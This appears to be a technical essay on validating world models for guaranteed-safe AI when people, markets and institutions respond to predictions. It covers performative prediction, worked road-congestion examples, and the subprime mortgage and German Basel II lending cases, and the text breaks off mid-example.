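# Validating world models of people, markets and institutions that respond to being acted on

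## Why past data cannot show how a system responds to being acted on

A world model predicts what will happen in the world if an AI system takes a given action. One proposed use is to check an action against the model before the AI system acts, and to permit, or *license*, the action only if the predicted consequences are acceptably safe. This depends on the model being right, so someone has to validate it, ordinarily by comparing its predictions with records of what has already happened.

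Checking a model against past data works reasonably well for a bridge, because steel under load behaves the same way whether or not an engineer has predicted its behaviour. But people, markets and institutions respond to predictions and to actions based on them. Drivers change their route after reading traffic forecasts, and borrowers rearrange their finances when they learn how a bank scores them. *Performativity* is the causal effect of a prediction, or of action based on it, on the thing predicted. Records from before anyone acted on the model's predictions don't show this effect, so a model can fit the past perfectly and fail as soon as it is used.

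### What a safety guarantee rests on

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) presents the most explicit version of the proposal, a family of approaches called "guaranteed safe AI". These approaches have three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings, including uncertainty. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable certificate that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The certificate is ideally a formal proof, but otherwise it may be an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

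A proof that a policy (the rule by which an AI system chooses its actions) is safe relative to a world model depends on the model's accuracy. Dalrymple and colleagues quantify this dependence. If the verifier has proved that the policy is safe in the model for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most q at each step, then the policy is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.001 and a thousand steps, that is only about 0.37. But if the validator estimates q from the model's errors on past data, then q is the error rate for a world in which the AI system wasn't acting, and the bound applies only to that world.

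Engineers can write some world models by hand, as they have for aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this is possible for AI systems that deal directly with human users or the world economy, because nobody can write sufficiently accurate equations for either. Those models must come from machine learning or some other automatic process, and many machine-learning methods make wrong predictions with high confidence in novel situations. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues tell the reader to assume "distributional shift", a change in the statistical pattern of the data between testing and use, because the use of powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented circumstances.

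One example is an autonomous car that drives a million miles without its test driver having to intervene. It seems fair to conclude that the car fails less than about once per million miles, as long as other drivers keep behaving as they did during the test. If they become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them, the conclusion may no longer hold, even though the car hasn't changed and the test miles were logged correctly.

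Guaranteed safe AI has a partial answer to this. The world model can specify a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting exactly what each person will do, and the verifier must then check the safety specification against every behaviour in the set. But the modeller still has to decide which behaviours to include. A set based on past behaviour may leave out the response to the AI system, and if the set is wide enough to be sure of including that response, the verifier may be unable to certify anything useful.

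Dalrymple and colleagues offer a more general reply to the worry that the social world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity could exist only in a world where sufficiently accurate world models are possible. That may be right, but it shows at most that an accurate model exists. A validator needs to determine from the available records whether a particular model is accurate.

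### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The problem is much older than AI. In *Wirtschaftsprognose* (1928), Oskar Morgenstern, an economist who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, recount his argument that a forecast published with authority and reach will cause economic activity that influences the outcomes it was meant to predict. Morgenstern took this to be a difference between the social world and the natural one, where, for example, predicting an eclipse does not change when it happens.

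Systems made up of people may not be the only ones that respond to predictions. *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) discusses A. Grünbaum's counterexample of a gun's fire-control system, which obeys only natural laws yet acts on predictions that alter what happens next. For validation, what matters is whether a prediction feeds back into the system it is about, as it very often does with people.

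People's responses to a forecast can make it false or true. If a traffic service predicts that a route will be clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up. If depositors believe a forecast that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and cause the failure. Palacio-Vera (2023) concludes in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that a false prediction may pass its test because people acted on it, and a correct one may fail for the same reason.

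*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) gave a formal answer to Morgenstern, as did Herbert Simon's work on election forecasts the same year. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which do not affect events, from public ones, which may. They showed that a public prediction can come true despite its own effects, provided that the outcome depends continuously on the prediction.

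For the one-dimensional proof, scale the outcome to lie between 0 and 1. Let R(p) be the outcome that follows when the forecaster publishes p, and suppose R is continuous. Define the gap between outcome and forecast as g(p) = R(p) − p.

- At p = 0 the gap is R(0), which is at least 0, because no outcome lies below 0.
- At p = 1 the gap is R(1) − 1, which is at most 0, because no outcome lies above 1.

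A continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero must equal zero at some point p* in between, by the intermediate value theorem. At that point R(p*) = p*, so a forecaster who publishes p* will be correct. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees such a point when the forecast covers several quantities at once.

So Morgenstern was wrong that publication must invalidate a forecast. But the theorem establishes only that p* exists, and gives a working forecaster no way to find it. Palacio-Vera stresses that the forecaster would have to know R, including how far the audience will believe the forecast, and that each degree of belief has its own p*. The forecaster may never find the right one. However, Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may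 not exist, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the prediction draws on a very narrow class of data.

### Two roads with the same past

Suppose a road's congestion, the share of its capacity in use at rush hour, has been 0.8 for years, and nobody has published a forecast of it in that time. Then a traffic service starts to publish a forecast p each morning. Some drivers who see a high forecast take residential streets instead, so a published forecast of p produces congestion of 0.8 − 0.5p.

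A model fitted to the historical record predicts congestion of 0.8. The service publishes that forecast, and congestion that morning is 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The record was accurate and the model fitted it exactly, yet the forecast was twice the true value. A published forecast p would have come true only if p = 0.8 − 0.5p, which gives p = 0.8/1.5, or about 0.533. This number is not in the record, and it depends on how much drivers trust the service. If their response were half as strong, congestion would be 0.8 − 0.25p, and the forecast that would come true would be 0.64.

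A second road also has congestion of 0.8, but it is the only way across a river, so its drivers can't switch routes. Congestion there stays at 0.8 whatever the service publishes, and the historical model is exactly right for this road.

The two roads have identical pasts, and this remains true if congestion varies randomly from day to day, as long as it varies in the same way on both. Any record of days without a published forecast is equally probable for a road that responds and for one that doesn't. Someone who starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely must therefore still think so, however many such days they observe. More data of this kind makes the estimate of the 0.8 more precise but provides no information about the 0.5. Testing the model on held-out days doesn't help, because those days also have no forecast.

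Any response of the form 0.8 − bp fits the record as well as these two do, and keeps congestion between 0 and 1 for every forecast if b is between −0.2 and 0.8. Across that range, publishing a forecast of 0.8 could produce congestion anywhere from 0.16 to 0.96. If the response doesn't have to be a straight line, the record doesn't rule out any level of congestion.

Suppose that an AI system is to publish the forecasts, and that the safety specification allows traffic equal to at most 0.1 of the road's capacity to divert onto the residential streets. A world model fitted to past data contains no diversion, so the verifier certifies the action. The proof is valid relative to the model, but on the first road the diverted traffic equals 0.4 of capacity, four times the limit. Publishing the self-consistent forecast of 0.533 would also violate the specification, even though the forecast would come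 true, because traffic equal to 0.267 of capacity would still divert.

Only some of the data collected after deployment can show how a system responds to being acted on. Suppose the service happens to choose 0.533 as its forecast and publishes it every morning. Congestion then matches the forecast every morning, but it would also match on a road where congestion was always 0.533, whatever the forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) makes the general point that when a predictor shapes outcomes to match its own predictions, an observer of the data could easily believe that it has no influence and is merely very accurate.

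Perdomo's main theorem is a modern successor to the 1954 result, but it does not require the response to be continuous. Imagine a third road that jams completely (congestion 1) when the forecast is below 0.5 and empties (congestion 0) when the forecast is 0.5 or more. No single forecast comes true on this road. But suppose the service picks its forecast at random, publishing 0.49 on slightly under half of mornings and 0.5 on the rest. Average congestion and the average forecast are then both about 0.495. Perdomo shows that suitable randomised forecasts always exist if outcomes are bounded, that a forecaster can find them efficiently, and that they can satisfy much more demanding checks than matching averages.

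The method's forecasts may be very poor. On the third road, every forecast is wrong by about half the road's capacity, and Perdomo constructs cases in which a predictor passes all the checks but explains none of the variation in outcomes. A bigger limitation for a validator is that the method learns from what happens after predictors are deployed, so someone who has only earlier records cannot use it.

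The argument from the two roads assumes that the past contains no variation in what the AI system will do, but it often contains some. Another service may have published forecasts for a while, or a similar road in another city may have had them for years. Such records carry information about the response, although a validator would need to know why forecasts went out on some days and not on others. If the earlier service published only on bad days, forecasts will seem to cause congestion. Background knowledge can also help, such as a map showing that the second road is the only river crossing, but checking the model against the congestion log makes no use of that knowledge.

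Giving the model the action as an input does not fully solve this problem. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) give a banking example in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. A bank predicts which applicants will default and charges the risky ones more interest, which makes them more likely to default. The bank could perhaps deal with this by predicting default for each given interest rate. But customers may also change their payment habits because they know that a model is judging them. The old records come from customers who had no such model to react to, so the correlations the model learned from those records would no longer hold. Kehrenberg and colleagues regard this second effect as harder to fix.

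### Distribution map, sensitivity and performative risk

Standard machine learning theory cannot describe this, because it assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution that no model can affect. In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues proposed a framework, performative prediction, that drops the assumption. It centers on the *distribution map*, a function D(θ) that gives the distribution of data the world produces once model θ is deployed. In the road example, the deployed model is the published number p. For the first road, D(p) puts all the probability on 0.8 − 0.5p, and for the second, it puts all the probability on 0.8 for every p. The historical record is a sample from only one of the map's distributions, the one produced when nothing is deployed.

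A world model inside a verifier affects people's behavior even though it is not published, because its predictions determine which actions the AI system may take, and people respond to those actions. This makes it different from Grunberg and Modigliani's harmless private predictions. Here θ most naturally stands for the policy that the world model permits, or for the threshold at which it permits actions. People may also anticipate the policy and respond to the general rule it sets, as well as to each action, which is the core of the Lucas critique in economics.

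The next definition measures how strongly the world responds. The distribution map has *sensitivity* ε if, for every pair of models θ and θ′,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε · ‖θ − θ′‖.

The distance on the right is between the two models' parameters, and W on the left is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of data. If each distribution is a heap of sand, W is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, counting the amount of sand moved times the distance it travels. If all the sand in each heap sits at a single point, W is the distance between the points. Sensitivity therefore limits how far the data can shift per unit of change in the deployed model's parameters, and a sensitivity of zero means the data don't respond to the model. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic (2024) summarize this in *Introduction to Performative Prediction* as "Similar models lead to similar distributions".

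The first road has a sensitivity of 0.5, since changing the forecast changes congestion by half as much. The second road has a sensitivity of 0. The third has no finite sensitivity, because moving the forecast from 0.49 to 0.5 moves congestion by 1, and an even smaller step across the threshold does the same. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic also give a policy example, in which a government subsidises everyone whose poverty score is below a cut-off. The sensitivity there is proportional to the fraction of people affected by a unit change in the cut-off, so it is higher when the cut-off is placed where many people's scores cluster than when it is out in the tail. In every case the sensitivity ε is a property of the world, not of the model's quality, and it can differ greatly between two models with the same record of accuracy.

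The last definition is of error. The ordinary risk of a model, Risk(θ, D), is its expected loss on data from a distribution D. Its *performative risk* is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

With squared error as the loss, the performative risk on the first road is (p − (0.8 − 0.5p))², or (1.5p − 0.8)². The table compares it with the result a test on past data would give.

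| Published forecast | Squared error on past data (both roads) | Squared error after publication, first road | Squared error after publication, second road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.533 | 0.071 | 0 | 0.071 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The test on past data ranks the three forecasts correctly for the second road, but for the first road it ranks the worst forecast highest.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write down an identity that separates what a historical test measures from what it misses. Let φ be whatever was deployed when the data were collected, which may be nothing at all. Then

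PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

A test on past data estimates the first term. The bracket is the effect of the response on the error, and it is zero when nothing responds. The identity is a tautology, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say, but it shows why improving the historical test doesn't help. A larger sample or a stricter statistical criterion improves only the estimate of the first term. For the first road and a forecast of 0.8, the first term is 0 and the bracket is 0.16, so all of the error is in the term the test doesn't measure. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that, in general, the data available under one deployed model give no information about how any other model would perform once deployed.

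Kehrenberg and colleagues split every problem in performative prediction into getting information about the distribution map and choosing a good model given that information. Someone who knew the map well enough to simulate it could try any number of deployments without touching the real world. A validator with only historical records knows just one point on the map, and not how the distribution changes when the deployment does.

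### Telling a response from outside change

Data can change after deployment for reasons unrelated to it, such as roadworks, higher fuel prices or a factory closing. The distribution map deliberately leaves out this kind of drift. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner state explicitly that the framework covers only how deploying the model changes the data.

In practice the two arrive mixed together. Suppose the traffic service publishes 0.8 on a road whose congestion used to be 0.8, and then observes 0.5. At least three stories fit:

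- Drivers responded with a slope of 0.375, and nothing else changed.
- Drivers responded with a slope of 0.5, while roadworks nearby pushed the underlying congestion up to 0.9.
- Nobody responded, and a new rail line took the underlying congestion down to 0.5.

If the service now publishes 0.4, congestion will be 0.65 in the first story, 0.7 in the second and 0.5 in the third. If it stops publishing, congestion will be 0.8, 0.9 or 0.5, respectively. Which story is true therefore matters to anyone deciding what to license next, but a before-and-after comparison can't tell them apart. Doing so would take something like a similar road, exposed to the same roadworks and the same rail line, for which nobody publishes a forecast.

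Outside drift would have happened without the AI system, so a validator can detect it in fresh records from places the system doesn't touch, and withdrawing the system won't reverse it. A response, however, is caused by deploying the system, and it changes again whenever the policy changes.

It is less certain whether a response disappears when the policy is withdrawn. The basic distribution map has no memory, so deploying the same model always produces the same data, regardless of what came before or how long the model has been running. People do have memory, and researchers have extended the framework to systems with memory. In the autonomous car example, the other drivers become aggressive only after they have got used to the car. A test that ended before then would have found no response, which would have been correct for those drivers during the test.

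## Estimating whether people or markets will respond, and how strongly

Records from before deployment can't show how people will respond to an AI system, so a validator has to start by asking who could react to it, what they would gain by reacting and how soon they would notice it. Asking only whether there will be any response isn't much use. In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) claim, based partly on fifteen years of applied work in government, that deployed machine-learning systems at the very least change behaviour. If they are right, the answer is yes for every system, but systems still differ in where the response appears, which way it pushes the model's errors and how large it is.

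### Channels of response

A response can come through five channels, and several may operate at once in the same system. The table gives typical answers for each channel, but the speeds are rough.

| Channel | Who responds | How soon | Direction | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People see the prediction | Anyone who reads it and can act on it | Minutes for a driver, hours or days for a depositor | Either: crowding defeats a forecast, panic confirms it | Usually, by ceasing to publish, unless the outcome is permanent, such as a failed bank |
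| People gain by changing what the model measures | The people whom the model scores, and firms that profit from good scores | Weeks to years, once they have worked out what counts | Mostly self-negating: a good score stops meaning a good outcome | Partly; they still know how the scoring works |
| The action changes the outcome directly | Whoever the action affects, even if they know nothing of the model | As fast as the action takes effect | Either, depending on the action | Sometimes; nobody can give back months spent in jail |
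| Others anticipate the policy | Firms, institutions and people who deal with the system repeatedly | Possibly before deployment, though it may take years to finish | Either | Slowly, because contracts, staffing and habits outlast the policy |
| Other automated systems react | Rival pricing, trading or recommendation systems | From fractions of a second to the next retraining | Either, sometimes swinging back and forth | Partly; the other systems may have learned from the data in the meantime |

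The traffic forecast described earlier defeats itself because people see it. The Black–Scholes–Merton formula, which gives a theoretical price for an option (the right to buy or sell an asset later at a price fixed now), is the standard example of a model that confirmed itself. As De Unánue and Sobrino recount, Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo argued in 2003 that the formula "made itself true" by shaping how traders behaved. MacKenzie later distinguished three grades of performativity: *generic*, where people merely use the model; *effective*, where using it changes what they do; and *Barnesian*, where that change makes the world more like the model. Option prices are supposed to be a Barnesian case. But prices could also have moved towards the formula because trading became cheaper and easier for unrelated reasons, so a validator can't tell from the convergence alone how much of it the formula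 caused.

People can respond to a prediction by changing the measurements it is based on. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on performative prediction, discusses this under the name *strategic classification*. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a family that buys books after learning that a model predicts students' success partly from the number of books at home. The score goes up, but the student is no better prepared. However, a borrower who starts paying bills on time to get a better credit score may really have become a safer borrower. We therefore need to find out whether the easiest way to improve a score also improves the outcome it is meant to predict.

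Direct effects don't depend on anyone knowing about the model, so keeping it secret doesn't prevent them. In the earlier bank example, the higher interest rate harms the borrower whether or not the borrower has heard of credit scoring. De Unánue and Sobrino describe a prosecutor's office that uses a score to decide which cases get attention. The score then affects which witnesses the office interviews and which evidence it analyses, so a low score can help make a case weak. Sometimes the institution wants its predictions to turn out wrong. Kehrenberg and colleagues mention American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. If the help works, the model's measured accuracy falls, and a validator who looks only at accuracy will mark down a system that did what the district wanted.

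Anticipation is easy to miss because the people who respond may not appear in the model's data. A model of mortgage default contains facts about borrowers, but the lender may be the one that changes its behaviour. A validator therefore has to list everyone the model scores and everyone whose decisions affect the data.

When other automated systems react, modest responses can add up to a large change. Suppose an AI system cuts a price by 1 unit, a rival's pricing program moves its own price by 0.9 units for each unit of change it observes, and the first system follows the rival in the same way. The first system's price then falls by a total of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3 units. If each response were 0.5 instead, the total would be about 1.3. If the product of the two responses reaches 1, the sum has no limit. In a test against rivals whose prices stay fixed, the price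 would fall by 1 in every case. Fybish and Susnjak report similar behaviour in the research on competing models, where small changes in what the competitors do can cause large changes in the data.

The records can also change even if nobody changes their behaviour in response to the model. If a bank lends only to applicants whom its model approves, its later data contain only approved loans. Fybish and Susnjak, following a classification of feedback loops by Nicolò Pagan and colleagues, note that in extreme cases a group can vanish from the training data this way. The bank will then judge the model on an ever narrower set of people and miss its errors about everyone else.

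### Strength and impact

After listing the open channels, a validator has to decide how much they matter. Fybish and Susnjak propose a grid with two axes. *Strength* is how much deploying the model changes the data later used to train or evaluate it. *Impact* is how large and severe the consequences of that change are, whether good or bad. Each axis has three levels, and the grid includes an example for every combination.

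| | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low strength** | Predicting earthquake aftershocks | Forecasting demand for a shop's stock | A model for exploiting a market once |
| **Medium strength** | Recommending music to one listener | Recommending products in an online shop | Risk scores for pre-trial detention |
| **High strength** | Computer-controlled characters in a game | Surge pricing for rides | Credit scoring |

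Fybish and Susnjak give advice for three zones of the grid. At low strength and low or medium impact, they recommend watching for outside drift and otherwise treating the model as an ordinary one. At medium or high strength and low impact, they consider automated retraining or optimisation safe enough. At high impact, whatever the strength, they advise against automatic retraining and want people to govern the system and redesign it where necessary. Online-shop recommendations and surge pricing fall outside all three zones as the text defines them, although Fybish and Susnjak suggest a technique for each.

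The grid is a reasonable way to organise a discussion, but placing a system on it depends mostly on judgement. Its levels are described in words ("noticeable", "moderate", "negligible"), and Fybish and Susnjak call this placement "a subjective assessment" and say that practitioners still need diagnostic tools. Two competent people could put the same system in neighbouring cells, and then disagree about whether it should be allowed to retrain itself.

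It is also hard to separate the impact axis from ordinary importance. Fybish and Susnjak say it should count only the consequences of the response. A hurricane forecast matters a great deal to the people in the storm's path, but its performative impact is negligible because it doesn't move the hurricane. Yet Fybish and Susnjak rate inventory forecasting as medium impact because bad forecasts lead to spoiled goods and lost sales. Those losses come from ordinary forecasting error, not from customers responding to the forecast.

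The definition of strength causes a more serious problem for licensing actions, because it doesn't measure how much an action changes the world. The one-time market exploit gets low strength because nobody retrains the model afterwards, even though the exploit permanently alters the market. A validator deciding whether to approve a single irreversible action would want to call that a strong response. In this example, the high impact rating puts the system in the strictest zone anyway.

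One way to make the levels less arbitrary is to work backwards from the safety specification. In the road example, the specification allowed diverted traffic equal to at most 0.1 of the road's capacity. If the service publishes a forecast of 0.8 and drivers divert in proportion to it, diverted traffic exceeds the limit once the slope of their response is greater than 0.1/0.8, or 0.125. "Could the slope be more than 0.125?" is a better question than "Is the strength medium?" because evidence can help answer it. A map of the river crossings or another city's records might settle it.

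### Mortgage lenders who stopped checking

The few measured cases give some idea of how large a response can be. Fybish and Susnjak note that researchers have demonstrated many proposed remedies only on theoretical models or synthetic data. Lending is an exception, because banks keep detailed records and defaults are easy to count.

In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) studied American subprime mortgages, home loans to borrowers with weak credit. Between 1997 and 2006, the share of new subprime loans that lenders securitised, or sold on to investors, rose from about 30% to almost 85%. Investors could see "hard" information, such as a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value, but couldn't verify "soft" information, such as a loan officer's impression that the applicant was about to lose their job.

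Suppose 100 loan applicants look identical on paper, but 80 would default with probability 5% and 20 with probability 40%. A lender that keeps its loans interviews everyone and turns the 20 away, so 5% of its loans default. A lender that sells its loans gets the same price whether or not it interviews anyone, so it stops interviewing and lends to all 100. Its default rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%. A default model fitted to the first lender's loans will still predict 5% for the second lender's, because the applicants look the same on paper.

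Rajan and colleagues fitted a standard statistical model of default to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold about 35% of subprime loans on average. They then used it, without refitting, to predict defaults within two years on loans from 2001 to 2006, when lenders sold about 70%. The model predicted too few defaults for every year's loans, and the shortfall grew. For loans from 2004, the average prediction was less than half the actual default rate of 13.9%, falling short by 7.8 percentage points.

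Several details support their explanation. The errors were larger for borrowers with low credit scores and small down payments, for whom soft information should matter most. From 2003 on, they were also larger for loans with little documentation of income. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006, as expected if lenders had stopped using anything else. When Rajan and colleagues ran the same kind of test entirely within the early period, predicting defaults on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000, the average error was close to zero.

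Falling house prices are the obvious rival explanation. They can't explain the error for 2004 loans, because the national index didn't drop below its level of two years earlier until August 2007, but they explain much of the error for later loans. The frozen model's predictions were 14.7 points too low for 2005 loans and 25.5 points too low for 2006 loans. Refitting the model each year on all earlier loans cut these errors to 8.3 and 15.1 points. Adding the change in house prices over the two years after each loan, which no forecaster could have known in advance, cut them to 4.9 and 6.1 points.

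Rajan and colleagues also considered whether cheaper funding had simply led lenders to accept riskier borrowers. If so, interest rates among people with the same credit score should have spread out, but they moved closer together. Another possibility was that borrowers had inflated their credit scores. An inflated score should fall soon after the loan, but such falls were more common among borrowers with high scores, whereas the model's errors were concentrated among those with low scores.

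*Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020) raises a later challenge that is harder to answer. It tests default models on millions of mortgages from 2004 to 2016, covering all kinds of borrowers. Both the traditional statistical method and machine learning could be very inaccurate when predicting loans from a different period, including loans made after 2008, when the private securitisation that Rajan and colleagues blame had almost disappeared. Kiefer and Mayock think such models are unstable even without securitisation, because the link between what a lender knows at the start of a loan and what later happens to the borrower's finances keeps changing with the economy.

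This doesn't refute the earlier study, since a model can fail for more than one reason, and general instability wouldn't obviously make interest rates bunch together at low credit scores. But it does make the failure of a default model weak evidence that lenders responded to anything. The 4.9 and 6.1 points that remain after controlling for house prices may be too high, because they include the effects of any other instability, or too low, because a model refitted on recent loans already reflects part of the lenders' response.

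The case is also limited as evidence of performativity because nobody introduced a model and observed the effect. The change was in the sale of loans, which Rajan and colleagues take as given without asking what caused it. Investors did rely on default models of the same type to value what they bought, so the lenders were responding to a market that priced loans on hard information. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), the published version, explains that lenders gained by making loans that rated well on the characteristics reported to investors, even if unreported ones pointed to a worse borrower.

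### Banks whose own models set their capital requirements

Something close to that did happen in Germany. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' capital, which can absorb losses, and they require more for riskier loans. Under the Basel II rules, introduced in 2007, a bank with a supervisor-approved model could use its own estimate of each borrower's probability of default to calculate the requirement, so a lower estimate reduced the capital it needed.

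The procedure for approving a bank's model resembles the one a validator might use to license an AI system's actions. A bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years and that the model neither overpredicted nor underpredicted defaults. It had to repeat the validation every year, and the supervisor carried out on-site audits. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015) examined a sample of 1,603 German banks. Only 45 of them applied for approval, but these made about half of the loans.

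Banks moved to the new system one portfolio at a time. For several years, a bank's estimates determined its capital requirement for some loans, while the models for its other loans were still waiting for approval. Banks reported estimates for both groups, so Behn and colleagues could compare models that determined capital requirements with similar models that didn't yet, over the same years.

| Loans from the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Estimate sets the capital requirement | Awaiting approval |
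|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, range over the years | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.9% | 7.7% |

The loans with the lower estimates defaulted more often. Where the estimates determined capital, they were 0.5 to 1 percentage point too low. For the loans awaiting approval, the estimates closely matched the default rate in the first year and were slightly too high afterwards.

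The two groups of loans could have differed in other ways, so Behn and colleagues also looked at firms that borrowed from two of these banks at once, where one bank's loan was under the new system and the other's wasn't. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same firm would default within a year, yet the estimate was systematically lower where it determined the capital requirement. The banks' choice of which loans to move first should, if anything, have had the opposite effect, because they started with the portfolios for which they had the most data and expertise.

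An unexpected recession doesn't explain the result either. The estimates were too low in every year, through both the downturn and the recovery, and the banks charged higher interest on the loans that their models rated as safer, which suggests they knew about the risk. They may instead have charged more because they had more market power over these customers, but the capital rules provide another test. The capital requirement rises steeply with the estimated probability of default when that probability is low and flattens out when it is high, so lowering the estimate slightly saves the most capital on apparently safe loans. The effect was largest for those loans. In the published version, *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) also found more underreporting at banks that stood to gain more from it.

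The evidence for a response is stronger here than in the mortgage case, mainly because each bank contained a comparison group. Banks changed their lending as well as what they reported. Loans they originated under the new system had higher default and loss rates, and the banks that adopted it increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that didn't.

Behn and colleagues cite two arguments that misreporting is not the only cause of such problems. Martin Hellwig has argued that many of the risks in these models depend on what the banks themselves do. Viral Acharya gives the example of the low capital requirement on securities backed by home loans, which led banks to buy so many of them that they became a danger to the whole financial system. An honest estimate of the risk of one such security, made before the rule existed, would have been wrong afterwards.

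### Applying these sizes to a new system

The direction and location of the errors carry over best from the two lending cases. In both, the model became too optimistic because the people who responded gained from making loans look safe. The errors were also concentrated where one could have predicted from the incentives alone. The German rules were public, so anyone could have worked out beforehand which loans would save the most capital per unit of underestimation of risk. A validator can make the same calculation for a new system by asking who gains from a favourable prediction and where a small change in the model's inputs would gain them the most.

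The sizes carry over much less well. For American mortgages from 2004, the actual default rate was about 2.3 times the prediction. In Germany, adding the shortfall of 0.5 to 1 percentage point to an average estimate of 1.8% gives a ratio of about 1.3 to 1.6. Suppose an AI system is to approve loans, its world model predicts that 4% will default, and the safety specification allows 7%. A response of the German size would bring defaults to between 5.1% and 6.2%, which is within the limit, but one of the American size would bring them to about 9.1%, which is over it. The two precedents are therefore more useful as a stress test than as an estimate. If a response that has already happened somewhere comparable would make the action break the specification, the validator needs a specific reason to think it won't happen here.

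Passing the stress test is weaker evidence. Researchers tend to study cases in which something went visibly wrong, so the published effects are probably larger than typical ones, but a response could still exceed them. Each published effect compares one regime with another. Neither study changed a model or threshold by known amounts to measure how far the data moved, so the effects aren't sensitivities in the sense defined earlier, and a validator can't use them to work out what would happen if the AI system's approval threshold moved by half as much.

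Both cases also involve professional lenders with a lot of money at stake, so they provide little evidence about how households would respond to the same incentives, and none about automated systems that react to one another.

The responses also differed in speed, which affects how to read a trial. In Germany, the underestimates were already there in 2008, the first year of the data and the year after the rules came in. In the American mortgage market, the gap between well-documented and poorly documented loans, one of the clearest signs of the lenders' response, didn't appear until the loans of 2003, and defaults on those loans took up to two more years to occur. A one-year trial might have caught the German response, but it would have missed the American gap.

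## Choosing what the model must get right after deployment

Once people respond to an AI system, "the model must be accurate" is an incomplete requirement, because the data used to judge the model depend on which model is in use. A validator should choose a more specific target before seeing any results. The table lists five options.

| Target | What it requires | What can check it | What it leaves open |
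|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on past data | Low error on records from before deployment | Existing records | How anyone will respond |
| Performative stability | No available model fits the post-deployment data better | Data from the deployed model | Whether a different deployment would do better |
| Performative optimality | The lowest error of all available models, each judged on the data its own deployment produces | Data from many deployments, or a trusted model of the response | Whether the low error comes from changing people's behaviour |
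| Calibration after deployment | Events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time | Data from the deployed model | Whether the outcomes are good |
| A bound on harm | Violations of the safety specification stay below a set rate once the policy is in force | Outcomes under the policy; beforehand, only a prediction of the response | Whether the forecasts are accurate in other respects |

### Stable models and optimal models

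A model θₛ is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces:

Risk(θₛ, D(θₛ)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θₛ)) for every available model θ.

A model θₒ is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk:

Risk(θₒ, D(θₒ)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) for every available model θ.

The definitions differ only in the data used to evaluate the models. For stability, every model is evaluated on the data that θₛ produces, while for optimality, each model is evaluated on the data that would exist if that model were in use.

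On the first road from the earlier example, both definitions pick the forecast of 0.533, because its error is zero, the lowest possible. The definitions can pick different forecasts when outcomes are partly random. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues showed this in 2020 with a biased-coin example that *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) adapts to loans.

Suppose a bank's borrowers fall into two equal groups, those with a long employment history (x = 1) and those with a short one (x = −1). The bank's model predicts that a borrower will repay with probability 1/2 + θx, so θ is the weight it gives to employment history. The true probability is 1/2 + (μ + εθ)x, where μ is the effect of employment history without the model and ε is how strongly repayment responds to the model's predictions. Repayment responds because borrowers with high scores get better terms,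 which make their loans easier to repay, and those with low scores get worse terms. Let μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. Before the bank uses any model, θ is 0, and 60% of the long-history group and 40% of the short-history group repay.

If the model predicts probability p for an event whose true probability is q, the expected squared error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities. The second is the unpredictability of the outcome, which is greatest when q is 1/2 and zero when the outcome is certain.

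Stability is easy to work out. The best fit to the data produced by θ is μ + εθ, so a stable model must satisfy θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.143. For optimality, the performative risk is

PR(θ) = (θ − μ − εθ)² + 1/4 − (μ + εθ)² = (1 − 2ε)θ² − 2μθ + 1/4,

which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25. The table gives the results for the long-history group. The short-history group is its mirror image, with the same errors.

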